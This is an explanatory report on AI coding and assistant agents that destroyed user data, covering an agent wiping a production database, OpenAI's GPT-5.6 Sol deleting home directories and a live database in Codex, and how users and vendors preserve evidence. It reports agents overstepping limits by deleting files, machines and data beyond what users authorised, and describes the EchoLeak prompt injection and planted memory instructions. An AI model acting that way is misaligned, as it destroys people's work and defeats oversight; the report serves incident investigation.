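Press coverage confused these roles. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrongly wrote that Cursor "is operated by Anthropic", and Leib wrongly called it Railway's code editor. A start-up called Anysphere made Cursor, and in April SpaceX held an option to buy the company. SpaceX signed a binding agreement in June, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO*. The purchase took effect on 14 August, according to a regulatory filing cited in Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). The same article describes Anthropic as a rival of SpaceX's owner. Anthropic is one of Cursor's suppliers, and the listing for Cursor's app on Slack, a workplace messaging service, also names models from OpenAI, xAI and Google.

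The mistake could affect where people send reports. A customer who believed Mallett might have written only to Anthropic, which had no access to the database and no control over Cursor's approval settings.

### How the companies responded

Railway changed the API within days. A delete request now only schedules the removal, and the customer has 48 hours to cancel it. Railway also delays deleting the backups. "One curl shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database," the company wrote in its *Changelog #0288* (2026). Curl is the command that the agent used to send its request.

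This is a good remedy because it works whatever caused the mistake, including the model's behavior, Cursor's settings or the customer's choice of token. However, a 48-hour delay that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, possibly before a small firm has noticed anything wrong. The delay also covers only deleted volumes. In May, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help in *Production Data Loss* after replacing a volume, and the reply on Railway's forum was that the grace period would not help if the old volume had been wiped rather than deleted. It also would not help if an agent with the database password emptied every table and left the volume in place, although ordinary backups should survive that.

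Abdelwahab promised to review how customers choose a token's scope, but Railway's *Public API* guide still lists no token type limited to particular operations. He recommends Railway's newer connection for AI tools, which uses short-lived tokens and leaves none on disk. Using it would have removed the credential this agent found. His claim that an agent cannot "go rogue" there because it has a fixed set of tools is too strong. An agent can still choose the wrong tool, or bypass the connection with an old token left in a file.

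Cursor and Anthropic contributed much less. ABC News asked both for comment and printed no reply from either. The Deep Dive reported that neither had issued a public statement, and neither appears to have done so since. Anthropic's silence is easier to defend because the company had already published the relevant test results. Cursor's silence leaves its other customers unable to tell whether the advertised guardrails would protect them.

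### Whom to tell first

A user in Crane's position should stop the agent and revoke the token, then report the failure to the company that can reverse the damage. For lost data, that is usually the company that stores it, and for an unwanted purchase, it is the shop or card issuer. The user should ask whether the company holds any copy that customers can't see, and ask for a person to check. Railway's two earlier customers did ask about hidden copies, so a first refusal may be worth challenging.

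Customers should report to the other companies the same day, without waiting for the first reply, because each company holds different evidence and some of it disappears quickly. Railway keeps audit logs for 48 hours on its cheapest plans, 30 days on the Pro plan and 18 months for large organisations, according to its *Audit Logs* guide. A customer on a cheap plan who waited two days for Cursor to answer could lose the log and the chance to cancel the deletion at about the same time. Railway's log also has no separate category for agents. It attributes each action to a user, Railway's staff or Railway's own software, so a deletion like this one would probably appear under the customer's name.

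Cursor and Anthropic may have even less. According to the Slack listing, neither Cursor nor its suppliers retain any data when a customer turns on Privacy Mode. If the same holds for the coding tool, the only full record of what the agent did may be on the customer's computer, so the customer should save it before asking either company to investigate.

The rental firms had no account with Railway or Cursor, so they could only report their losses to PocketOS and rely on Crane to pass the reports on.

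## OpenAI Codex in 2026 and the path from scattered complaints to a fix

In July 2026, several users reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had deleted their data. OpenAI made both the model and Codex, the coding agent that ran it, so these users had only one company to contact, whereas PocketOS had to deal with three other companies after it lost a database. But the users complained in separate posts on X, and OpenAI had to work out which posts described the same fault.

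### The warning before release

OpenAI released Sol on 9 July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that Sol was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to go beyond what the user intended, though "absolute rates remain low". The warning was already in a preview of the card published two weeks before the release, as Сизов (2026) points out in *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли*. OpenAI blamed this behavior on overeagerness and a tendency to assume that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. An agent should delete something only if doing so is clearly allowed.

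The finding came from a simulation in which Sol and GPT-5.5 each picked up OpenAI staff's coding sessions from the same early points, using simulated tools. An automated monitor graded the final turn from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored its staff's real use of Sol. It cautioned that the results were a better guide to risk inside the company than outside it.

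One of the real cases involved virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. A user authorised Sol to delete machines 1, 2 and 3. When Sol couldn't find those names in one location, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It stopped after the user objected, and acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost. This agent-safety incident happened inside OpenAI and closely resembled what customers would soon report.

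The card also reports a test of whether a model can finish a coding task without overwriting the user's changes. OpenAI had deployed earlier models with extra instructions to be careful, but it trained GPT-5.6 to work without them. Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites and matched it on a measure that also counts whether the model finished the task.

### Three reports in July

On Friday 10 July Matt Shumer, founder of the AI start-up OthersideAI, posted that Sol had deleted "almost ALL" of his Mac's files. He was using Codex's high-autonomy Ultra mode, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*. A sub-agent, which the main agent starts to do part of the job, misread a folder path during a clean-up and began erasing his home directory, where a user's documents and settings are stored. Shumer stopped it after most of the files were gone.

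Three days later Bruno Lemos, a Brazilian developer, wrote that Sol had deleted his entire production database. 鹭羽 (2026) reports in *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* that Lemos had asked only for a small set of test data to try out his application on his own computer. He had made a manual backup an hour earlier.

The third developer, Joey Kudish, said Sol had finished his task correctly and then started a clean-up he had not requested. Sol passed a wrong or incomplete path to a sub-agent, which began deleting files from his home directory, according to Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. Kudish also had backups.

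The three posts were enough to justify an urgent investigation, because two of them described an agent deleting files in a home directory during a clean-up. But three posts can't show that Sol deletes files more often than other models do, and Сизов rightly says that many other things can make an AI system misbehave.

### How a clean-up can reach the wrong folder

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, gave OpenAI's explanation on X on 16 July. The company had investigated "a handful of reports", he wrote in the statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, and the deletions most commonly occurred under these conditions:

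- The user had enabled full-access mode and was running Codex without a sandbox (an isolated area that limits what an agent can reach) and without auto-review.
- The model tried to change a setting called HOME in order to define a temporary directory.
- The model made "an honest mistake" and deleted the folder that HOME normally points to.

By default, Codex can write only inside the project folder, has no network access and must ask before going further, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Full-access mode removes these limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise between the two called auto-review, in which a separate agent approves or denies any action that would cross the sandbox boundary.

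HOME is an environment variable, a named value that programs look up when they need it. Suppose that Ana keeps her files in /Users/ana and a program needs a scratch folder that it can throw away afterwards. The program points HOME at the scratch folder so that other tools will leave their files there, and plans to remove whatever folder HOME names once the work is done. The commands below only print the folder's name and delete nothing:

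```
# First command window
HOME=/tmp/scratch
echo "$HOME"      # prints /tmp/scratch

# Second command window
echo "$HOME"      # prints /Users/ana
```

The change to HOME lasts only as long as the first window. The same clean-up command, run in the second window, would delete Ana's real files. Coding agents often start a fresh session for each command, so they can easily make this mistake. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said whether Sol made this mistake or a related one. Either way, the program should give the scratch folder its own variable and check that the full path is inside the temporary directory before deleting anything.

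This doesn't explain what happened to Lemos. Ticong reports that Lemos's screenshot showed output from Sol stating that it had "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Integration tests check that the parts of a program work together, and they often empty the database first so that every run starts from the same state. If they run on a live database, they can erase real data. 鹭羽 places the loss slightly later, in a clean-up after the tests. Sol's statement needs to be verified, as the Replit agent's did, but on either account a check on HOME would not have saved the database. The default sandbox might have saved it if the database was on another machine, because Codex would have needed approval to use the network.

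Some press coverage made Sottiaux's explanation sound more complete than it was. He wrote that the deletions "most commonly" happened this way, but Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* changed this to "almost always". A support agent who relied on the stronger version might turn away a user whose files had disappeared for some other reason.

### Grouping reports by cause

Sottiaux's team had sorted through complaints before. In autumn 2025 users were saying that Codex had got worse, but OpenAI's own usage and main product metrics showed no immediate evidence of it. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025; Tibo is Sottiaux's nickname) describes the team's response. The team improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had run it, and was soon triaging more than 100 issues a day. A small group then investigated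 possible causes one at a time, either ruling them out or fixing what they found.

While investigating complaints about quality, the team found several small problems and no single large one. One of them was a safety hazard. When Codex failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted and recreated the file, so an interruption between those steps could lose it. The team found this about eight months before Shumer's post.

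The same method works for incidents. Codex's public issue form has fields for the version, subscription, model and platform, so an engineer can count reports by these fields before reading any. In a later report, *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger entered version 0.166.0, a Business subscription, GPT-6 Sol and Linux.

Failure reports should also include the permission setting. In OpenAI's forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a user in Australia reported on 7 March that files had vanished from the desktop and several project folders while GPT-5.4 was running in full-access mode. Grouping reports by permission setting would have connected Sol's deletions in July with complaints from four months earlier, whereas a vendor that grouped them only by model would have treated the deletions as new.

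The exact software version also matters. Vaughan (2026) reports in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that on 13 July OpenAI reversed a faulty change to auto-review's instructions. Someone who lost files that week with auto-review on might have been affected by that change rather than the HOME mistake.

After sorting the reports by version and setting, engineers need the command that was run. Users can't always provide it (a Windows user who reported a mass deletion on 12 August had not found it), so the vendor may have to search its own logs. If several sessions contain the same pattern, such as a change to HOME followed by a forced deletion, the failures probably share a cause. Engineers can then try to reproduce the failure on a disposable machine with a dummy home directory.

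The outcome was the same in all five of the cases below, but the cause was not:

| Report | What disappeared | What the evidence points to | Same fault as Shumer's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumer, 10 July | Most of a home directory | A misread HOME path | Yes |
| Kudish, July | Files in a home directory | A wrong path passed to a sub-agent | Probably |
| Lemos, 13 July | A live database | Tests that emptied its tables | No |
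| Windows user, 4 August | A whole home directory | Stored text that ran as a command | No |
| Mac user, 22 September | The Documents folder | Possibly the Codex app itself | Probably not |

The August case looked most like Shumer's. A user asked Codex to audit the files from earlier sessions, and it deleted the home directory. Vaughan (2026), in *Data as Code*, traces the deletion command to Codex's own safety instructions, which were stored in a session file. The command line mistakenly ran that text as code. An engineer who saw only "home directory deleted, Codex" would have marked the report as a duplicate and missed a second fault.

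The September report, in the same forum thread, came from someone helping a friend. Codex was running in its sandbox with approvals on, and the session log contained no command that deleted the Documents folder. The Mac's Trash had changed five seconds before the app created its own folder, and before the agent had run anything. The writer suspected that the app's first launch caused the deletion, but this is unconfirmed. If the installer was at fault, retraining the model would not fix the problem.

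Public databases also differ in what they count as one incident. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, an AI-generated entry, groups all the July losses together. The AI Incident Database has separate entries for Shumer and Lemos and links them as similar, which is more useful to anyone looking for a cause.

Once engineers have a fix, they need a regression test, an automatic check before each release that the old fault hasn't returned. This is harder for an agent than for ordinary software because the agent doesn't fail every time. If a fault appears once in 10,000 sessions, a vendor would need about 30,000 sessions without a failure to be 95% confident that it had become rarer. It is much easier to recreate the dangerous moment directly, with HOME changed and a clean-up about to start, and confirm that the software around the model blocks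 the deletion.

### The fixes and the missing post-mortem

OpenAI released Codex 0.144.5 on the day of Sottiaux's statement. According to Vaughan's *Destructive Command Defence in Depth* (2026), the new version recognised more forms of forced deletion and gave clearer reasons for rejecting a command. Vaughan's articles disagree about what Codex does when it detects a forced deletion, which matters to anyone who leaves an agent working overnight. *Destructive Command Defence in Depth* says Codex asks for approval, while *The Agentic Blast Radius* says it blocks the command outright.

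Sottiaux also promised to update the developer message (standing instructions that the model receives), guide more users towards safer permission modes and add safeguards to the software around the model. He said a detailed post-mortem would follow "in the coming days", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* wrongly says he promised to update the developer documentation, which would have protected only the people who read it.

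Another Codex release on 5 August made auto-review's defaults safer and permission changes easier to see, according to Vaughan (2026) in *Codex CLI v0.146.1 Least-Privilege Runtime*.

No OpenAI post-mortem can be found, nor any OpenAI text about the fixes reported later that month. The details come from two brief second-hand summaries. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), dated 20 August and based on another outlet's report, says that Codex now verifies the target of any deletion command before running it, and that OpenAI blocked a way for users to enter full-access mode by accident. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists an instruction not to reuse system variables such as HOME, stronger automated checks on risky deletions, and more training against destructive behaviour.

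Checking the target is the best of these measures because, like Railway's 48-hour delay, it doesn't depend on the model behaving well. The new instruction and extra training should make the mistake less common, but they can't rule it out. Neither summary mentions tests that empty a live database, so Lemos has no public assurance that OpenAI has dealt with the fault that affected him.

A proper post-mortem would have covered which versions contained the fault, when each fix shipped, whether the new check still works in full-access mode, and how many people lost files.

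### What "extremely rarely" leaves out

Sottiaux said such deletions happen "extremely rarely". He may well be right, but he didn't give the number of deletions or sessions. The "handful" he mentioned was the number of reports OpenAI had investigated, which leaves out any deletions that users blamed on themselves or never reported.

The rate of file deletions can depend heavily on which sessions are counted. Suppose, for illustration, that Codex ran 10 million sessions in a week, that 1% of them used full access without auto-review, and that ten of those ended in a deletion. The rate would be one in a million across all sessions but one in 10,000 among the sessions at risk. A developer who ran 20 such sessions a day for 250 working days would have a roughly 40% chance of losing files within the year. Both rates would be correct, but only the second would help that developer decide whether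 to use full access.

OpenAI previously published an estimate for a bug it found in its 2025 investigation, which made Codex switch languages in the middle of an answer and affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Deletions are harder to count because they happen on customers' computers, but OpenAI's servers generate the commands that cause them, so staff could at least search the sessions the company had retained.

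The closest thing to a published rate for Sol comes from the simulation before release. Vaughan's *The Agentic Blast Radius* gives 0.019% for Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5, attributing both figures to the system card, and argues that a heavy user who triggers thousands of actions a day should expect a destructive one within a working week. That estimate is too high because OpenAI graded turns, each of which can contain many actions, and level 3 also covers offences such as disabling monitoring or uploading sensitive data. Still, if the rate held for a developer who gave Codex 100 turns of work a day, a level 3 incident would happen about once every ten working weeks. The absolute rate is low, but many people would not call incidents at that frequency extremely rare.

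### What the warning excuses

The warning does count in OpenAI's favour, because the company published an unflattering result before release, with a specific example, and advised users to supervise the agent during long coding tasks. Shumer acknowledged that he had used full-access mode, and later advised others not to give the model full access on any important device. In the forum thread, a student who had lost 700 GB to the earlier GPT-5.4 model called the loss "partially my fault".

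But few customers read a system card before starting work, and a warning is much more useful on the screen where they choose the permission setting. Supervision also does little to stop a command that can erase thousands of files before anyone reacts, as Shumer found. Sottiaux himself didn't rely on the warning, and wrote that this was "not how we want the system to behave", even in full-access mode.

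The warning makes OpenAI's position worse in one respect. The company knew that Sol was more likely to overstep and had seen it remove working copies of code from the wrong machines, so it had good reason to check deletion targets before the release. The company also doesn't rely on warnings for its own staff. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the controls, boundaries and monitoring records it uses to govern coding agents internally.

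Users also had understandable reasons for choosing full access. One person in the thread turned it on because Codex couldn't create files in its sandbox without running Python scripts, and later lost about 240 GB. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the default mode needs frequent human approval, which is why OpenAI introduced auto-review in April. But auto-review can also fail. According to Vaughan, it approved deleting a user's entire project that same month, after the agent wrongly decided that a rewrite was finished enough to clean up. He says the model was Sol, which is unlikely because OpenAI didn't release Sol until July.

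Blaming users makes sense only if they chose the risk. If Renascence is right that some could enter full-access mode unintentionally, OpenAI can't assume that everyone who lost files had chosen that risk. The session records may show how each user's setting changed, and OpenAI should check them before telling any user that they accepted the risk.

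## What a user should record and ask the vendor to preserve

An investigator can check an agent's settings and commands only if somebody has kept the records. The vendor may delete its copies within weeks, and the agent may already have destroyed the copies on the user's computer. After a loss, the user should save the local evidence quickly and ask the vendor to preserve its own records.

### A careful report with gaps

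On 12 August 2026 a Windows user lost files from the root of the C: drive, the Program Files folder and other directories while using the Codex app. The cause was a recursive deletion, which removes a folder and everything inside it. Windows still started, but many of its functions and installed programs no longer worked. The user then described the incident on OpenAI's forum.

The post is better than most. It places the deletion between about 21:48 and 21:55, so an engineer has only about seven minutes of one account's activity to search. It also identifies the disk as a 1 TB solid-state drive and lists what the user had not done to it, such as formatting it or reinstalling Windows. These details rule out some other explanations for the missing files.

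The user also separated facts from guesses. The visible task that day was mainly about a faulty plug-in for CorelDRAW 2020, a drawing program. The user had not found the command that did the damage and did not claim to know the cause. This helps because a confident guess might lead an engineer to investigate the wrong cause.

The user then asked OpenAI eight specific questions in the post, such as which command ran and whether anyone approved it. An engineer with the right records could answer nearly all of them. The user offered the session identifier, screenshots and any available logs, but asked for a private channel to share them because the logs could reveal sensitive information.

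The August post leaves out several basic facts, including the app version, the model, the permission mode and the time zone. In March, a reply in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, signed Tej and apparently from OpenAI's support team, asked another Windows user for the last instruction before the deletion, the project folder's path, any logs, and whether the commands had needed manual approval. Of these, the August post offers only the logs.

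The most serious omission is the permission mode. One of the eight questions is whether the app's sandbox worked as intended, but in full-access mode there would have been no sandbox. The user argues that Codex should ask for confirmation even when someone has granted broad permissions, which suggests full access but doesn't confirm it.

The post also asks OpenAI to investigate the logs but doesn't ask it to keep them. No reply from OpenAI is visible. If nobody acted on the post for a month, some of the records may no longer exist.

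### What to do first

A user who discovers that an agent has destroyed data should take these steps in order:

1. Stop the agent by closing the whole application, and check that its commands have ended too. One user in the forum thread asked for a Stop button that really ends the running command, which suggests that Codex's button may not. Pause cloud syncing as well, so that it doesn't copy the deletion to other devices.
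2. From another device, revoke the passwords, tokens and payment methods that the agent could use. Write down each token's name first, because a hosting company's log may identify the agent's requests by it.
3. Stop writing to the affected disk. Don't install recovery software on it, reinstall the operating system or ask the agent to look for the files.
4. Copy the local session record to a different disk and leave the original unchanged.
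5. Write down the app version, the model, the permission mode, the session identifier and the time of the loss, with the time zone.

The disk needs protection because deleting a file usually leaves its contents in place until new data overwrites them. On a solid-state drive, the contents can disappear sooner because the operating system uses a feature called TRIM to flag areas it no longer needs, which the drive can then erase in the background. TRIM was on in the August case, and the user warned that recovery might be incomplete. In the March thread, one person who had lost 700 GB admitted to panicking and doing "all the wrong things" afterwards. Another participant advised removing the disk and reading it from a second computer without writing to it.

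Protecting the disk can conflict with copying the session record, which is usually on the same disk. Reading the record does no harm, but a running computer keeps writing to the disk in the background. Codex may add to this. Windows Report's *OpenAI Codex CLI Bug May Wear Out SSDs With Excessive Logging* describes complaints in June that the command-line version was constantly writing diagnostic data to a local database. Someone with a good backup can copy the record first, but someone who has lost irreplaceable files and has no backup should shut the computer down and use a second machine to extract the record later.

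Codex normally keeps its transcripts in .codex/sessions in the user's home directory, with archived ones in a neighbouring folder, according to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting*. Claude Code keeps plain-text transcripts under .claude/projects and deletes them after 30 days unless the user changes the setting, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*.

The user should copy the raw session files and not rely on the history the app displays. In *Codex Desktop main process crashes after built-in browser tab.close()*, another Windows user compared local records after a series of crashes and found that the database behind the visible history had stopped keeping up with the raw session file, so the app showed out-of-date tasks. Those crashes began after an update on 25 August, so they don't explain the deletion on 12 August. But the person who lost files in that deletion mentions reviewing the task history,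 and the raw files might contain the missing command.

An angry user may also want to delete the conversation or uninstall the app, but OpenAI's *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app* warns that support staff cannot restore a deleted Codex chat.

The details in the last step take a few minutes to collect. The Codex app and the command-line tool can run different versions of the agent, so the user should say which one was running. Sending feedback from inside the conversation produces a session identifier. The time zone matters because servers usually keep their logs in universal time (UTC). A failure at 21:48 on 12 August in New York happened at 01:48 on 13 August in UTC, so an engineer who guessed the wrong zone could search the wrong day.

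### A model report

The details in this example are invented:

> **Subject: Codex deleted files outside my project. Please preserve the logs.**
>
> Between 14:02 and 14:06 UTC on 3 November 2026, Codex deleted files from two folders outside my project. I have closed the app and revoked the tokens it could read.
>
> **Setup:** Codex app 1.2.3 on Windows 11, session EXAMPLE-4471, default permissions with approvals on. The project folder is D:\shop.
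>
> **My last instruction:** "Delete the old build files."
>
> **What I know:** D:\photos and D:\invoices are empty. I have a backup of the invoices but not the photos. My session record shows a recursive deletion at 14:03:11. I don't remember approving it.
>
> **What I suspect:** The command may have received an empty folder name.
>
> **Please tell me:** Which folder did the command target? Did the app ask for approval and, if it was given, who or what gave it? Was the sandbox on?
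>
> **Please preserve:** The full record of this session and any sub-agents, including prompts, reasoning, tool calls, approvals and errors; the app and model versions; and any changes to my permission settings since 1 November. Please suspend routine deletion of these records until we agree in writing that the case is closed. By 10 November, please confirm what you hold and when you would otherwise delete it.
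>
> I can send my copy of the log through a private channel.

The request covers the whole session because the cause may have occurred hours before the deletion. In Lemkin's Replit case, an investigator would have needed to know whether his instruction to freeze the code was still in the model's context. The request lists the types of record so that a support agent is less likely to save only the visible chat. It also asks when the records will be deleted. Even if the vendor refuses to keep them longer, the user then knows how much time is left to press the request.

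A vendor may not agree to preserve records. By default, OpenAI deletes the monitoring logs for its API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models, within 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if this is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm". Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* lists exceptions for legal duties, enforcement of the company's usage policy and separate agreements with customers. These exceptions leave room for a user's request, but neither company promises to grant one. In the March thread, a user in Australia described asking OpenAI's privacy team to preserve and provide all their session logs, because Codex had destroyed the local copies. The user didn't report an answer.

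Sending feedback can preserve a record faster than a written request. Claude Code's feedback command sends Anthropic the full conversation history, including code. Anthropic keeps it for five years instead of the normal 30 days, and no one at the company has to approve the extension.

However, the user gives up some privacy by sending feedback. OpenAI may train its models on an entire conversation if the user sends feedback about it, even if they have opted out of training. Claude Code's command can also create an issue in a public code repository, so the user should check before agreeing to that step. Feedback is a good choice for a session with nothing confidential, but a law firm or hospital should make a written request instead. The user should send the same request to every company that may hold part of the record, through a channel that provides a dated receipt.

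### Which evidence answers which question

Ezell and colleagues add cognitive errors to the system and contextual factors described earlier. An agent may overlook an input, misinterpret it, choose a bad course of action or make mistakes in carrying out a good one. The researchers use "cognitive" to describe visible flaws in behaviour, not to suggest that the agent has a human-like mind. System and contextual factors lead to these errors, which occur immediately before the harm.

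The user's prompts, the web pages the agent read and the details of its tools can reveal contextual factors, while the vendor's standing instructions and change logs can reveal system factors. Only a few records help identify all three kinds of cause, chiefly the model's reasoning, its actions, and the times and identifiers attached to them.

The table applies this framework to the eight questions from 12 August. The last column is inferred from how Codex works.

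| Question for OpenAI | Record that could answer it | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Which session or task started the deletion? | Identifiers and times in the activity log | User and OpenAI |
| What was the exact command? | Tool calls in the activity log | User and OpenAI |
| Which folder was it working in? | Log of the software that ran the command | User |
| What path or variable did it receive? | The full text of the tool call | User and OpenAI |
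| How did the computer work out the target? | Tool information, including the command shell and its variables | User |
| Did the command need or receive approval? | Approval record and permission setting | User, possibly OpenAI |
| Why did it reach files outside the project? | The model's reasoning, with the answers above | Mainly OpenAI |
| Did the app's restrictions work? | Permission setting, system documentation and change log | User and OpenAI |

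Suppose an agent tries to delete everything in a folder whose name is stored in a variable. If the variable is empty, the path may shrink to the root of the drive. The command could still look harmless in the activity log, which shows the variable's name and not its value. Details of the command shell could reveal that the variable was empty (a contextual factor). A change log might show that an update had stopped setting it (a system factor). The model's reasoning might show that the agent never checked the value (a cognitive error). Fixing only one of these problems could leave the others in place.

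The model's reasoning is better evidence than a confession because the model produces it before acting, not in response to an accusation. It still isn't conclusive. Ezell and colleagues caution that the written reasoning doesn't always match the process that led to the action.

Users often have information the vendor lacks, such as which accounts they connected and what software they had installed. A browser agent's log may consist of screenshots that don't show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's terms in an earlier session. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording a tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses it. So after an unwanted purchase, the user should save the cart, the order page and the confirmation email before cancelling anything.

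### How far public information goes

EchoLeak is the name of the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw mentioned at the start, which let an email draw out private information. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Working only from public information, Ezell and colleagues could explain part of the failure:

- **System factors:** The software around the model did not catch the malicious email coming in or the confidential data going out. Its design isn't public, so outsiders can't fully determine why.
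- **Contextual factors:** An attacker could put a malicious request in an inbox that Copilot was able to read. Little is known publicly about what such an email has to contain.
- **Cognitive errors:** Copilot either failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's requests, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway.

The two possible errors need different fixes. If Copilot couldn't tell whose instructions it was reading, Microsoft would need to mark or separate outside text more clearly. If it could tell but obeyed anyway, clearer labels might not help much, and Microsoft would need to train the model to refuse or use software to block the action. The model's reasoning could help show which error occurred.

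Investigators would also need the email, the intermediate prompts and Copilot's output. Documentation of the defences before and after the fix would help them judge whether Microsoft had removed the underlying weakness or only blocked one form of the attack.

A customer who suspected such an attack could disconnect the agent from the inbox and save the email with its technical headers. Deleting the email, as people usually do with suspicious messages, could destroy the best contextual evidence.

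### Extra records for a compromised agent

Pustozerova and colleagues consider that framework too narrow when an attacker may have taken control of an agent, so they recommend three additional kinds of record.

The first is a history of what the agent read from its memory and wrote to it. An attacker could plant a false instruction in an agent's long-term memory weeks before the agent uses it. A log of the final session would show the agent reading the instruction but not how it got there. A user who suspects a planted instruction should save a copy of the memory before clearing it.

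Investigators also need to trace how a task was delegated, from the person or agent that started it to the one that carried out the harmful action, including the identity and permissions used at each step. This trace can show whether an agent acted through the user's account or through its own account with wider access.

Finally, Pustozerova and colleagues want a record of all messages between agents, because a failure can arise from the way agents interact even if each one works as intended. This record would also be useful after accidents. In Kudish's case, Sol apparently passed a faulty path to a sub-agent, and someone reading only the sub-agent's log might conclude that it had simply followed instructions.

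They also warn that a compromised agent could alter its own logs. An agent with full access can also destroy its logs by accident, as the Australian user found. At least one copy should therefore be somewhere the agent cannot write to, such as the vendor's servers or a disconnected drive. The user and the vendor can then check their copies against each other.

Few users could collect all this themselves, so the model report includes a request for sub-agents' records. A user whose agent has long-term memory should also request the memory's history. Pustozerova and colleagues acknowledge that such extensive logging is expensive and conflicts with the principle of keeping as little personal data as possible. They leave open which records should be compulsory.

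### How long the records last

Many of the relevant deadlines fall at about 30 days. The periods below come from the company pages already named, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and OpenAI's guide to its compliance logs for large organisations.

| Service | How long the vendor normally keeps records |
|---|---|
| Codex chats in a ChatGPT account | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
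| Temporary ChatGPT chats | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API | Monitoring logs for up to 30 days; other records vary by feature |
| OpenAI compliance logs | 30 days |
| Claude Code on personal plans | 30 days, or five years if the user allows training |
| Claude Code on business plans | 30 days as standard |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days, or up to two years if flagged as a policy violation |

A saved chat may not contain everything an investigator needs, so the user shouldn't assume that Codex's longer period covers the whole activity log. Delay can also use up much of a 30-day limit. One user in the March thread began a disk recovery that the software estimated would take 18 days. Waiting for it to finish before writing to a vendor with that limit would leave only 12 days for the vendor to read and act on the request.

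OpenAI's *Governance* describes a service that lets large organisations export detailed Codex activity logs for investigations. Organisations that want to keep the logs for longer than 30 days need to download them continuously, so an employee who loses files should tell the administrator the same day.

**Zero retention.** Some business customers have contracts under which the vendor doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. A preservation request can't recover data the vendor never stored. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for businesses using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, while OpenAI was testing a way to monitor its most advanced models for misuse without keeping customers' data.

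Anthropic still keeps data from these models and their successors for at least 30 days by default. But it now lets eligible businesses temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. The company is also introducing a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the customer can use its own records to investigate and may choose to share them with OpenAI. This arrangement protects confidential work but makes the customer responsible for preserving the evidence. A business with a zero data retention contract should set up its own logs before it gives an agent access to anything valuable. It should also find out what outside tools record, since OpenAI's retention rules don't govern data that an agent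 sends to another company.

The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to be kept for at least six months. This will rarely help someone whose coding agent deletes files. Pustozerova and colleagues report that the EU has postponed the high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The law also doesn't specify that the logs must include tool calls, memory changes or delegation. Even six months may be too short if an attacker has tampered with an agent's memory gradually.

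### Preserving logs without handing them over

The Australian user asked OpenAI in one request to preserve a log, which means suspending its deletion, and to hand it over. Separate requests are better, because a vendor may have good reasons to withhold a log but far fewer to delete it.

OpenAI has preserved data for a lawsuit without automatically giving it to The New York Times, which had sued it. A US court ordered the company to keep ChatGPT and API data that it would normally have deleted. *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that OpenAI stored the data separately and allowed only a small, audited legal and security team to access it. OpenAI's duty to keep new data under the order ended on 26 September 2025.

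OpenAI opposed the order because it required the company to keep a vast number of people's conversations indefinitely. That objection hardly applies when a user asks the company to keep one of their own sessions until an investigation ends.

A vendor may not want to hand over records that reveal its standing instructions to the model or the design of its safety filters. Pustozerova and colleagues add that an attacker could deliberately cause an incident so that the report exposes confidential information. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports could contain redacted logs, while the developer keeps the full versions for investigators.

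These concerns don't justify withholding everything, because a user's own prompts and the text of a command that ran on the user's computer are not the vendor's trade secrets. OpenAI could answer most of the eight questions from 12 August by providing the command, its target, the approval record and the permission setting. If explaining the failure requires more sensitive material, an independent investigator could examine it on the vendor's premises, as Ezell and colleagues recommend for severe incidents.

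Logs can also expose other people's private information. An agent that manages an inbox reads messages from people who never agreed to share them with an investigator, and a coding agent may see customer records or passwords. OpenAI advises users to check logs for sensitive information before sharing them. The user should remove these details from a copy and keep the original intact, because careless editing can remove a file path or timestamp needed to explain the failure.

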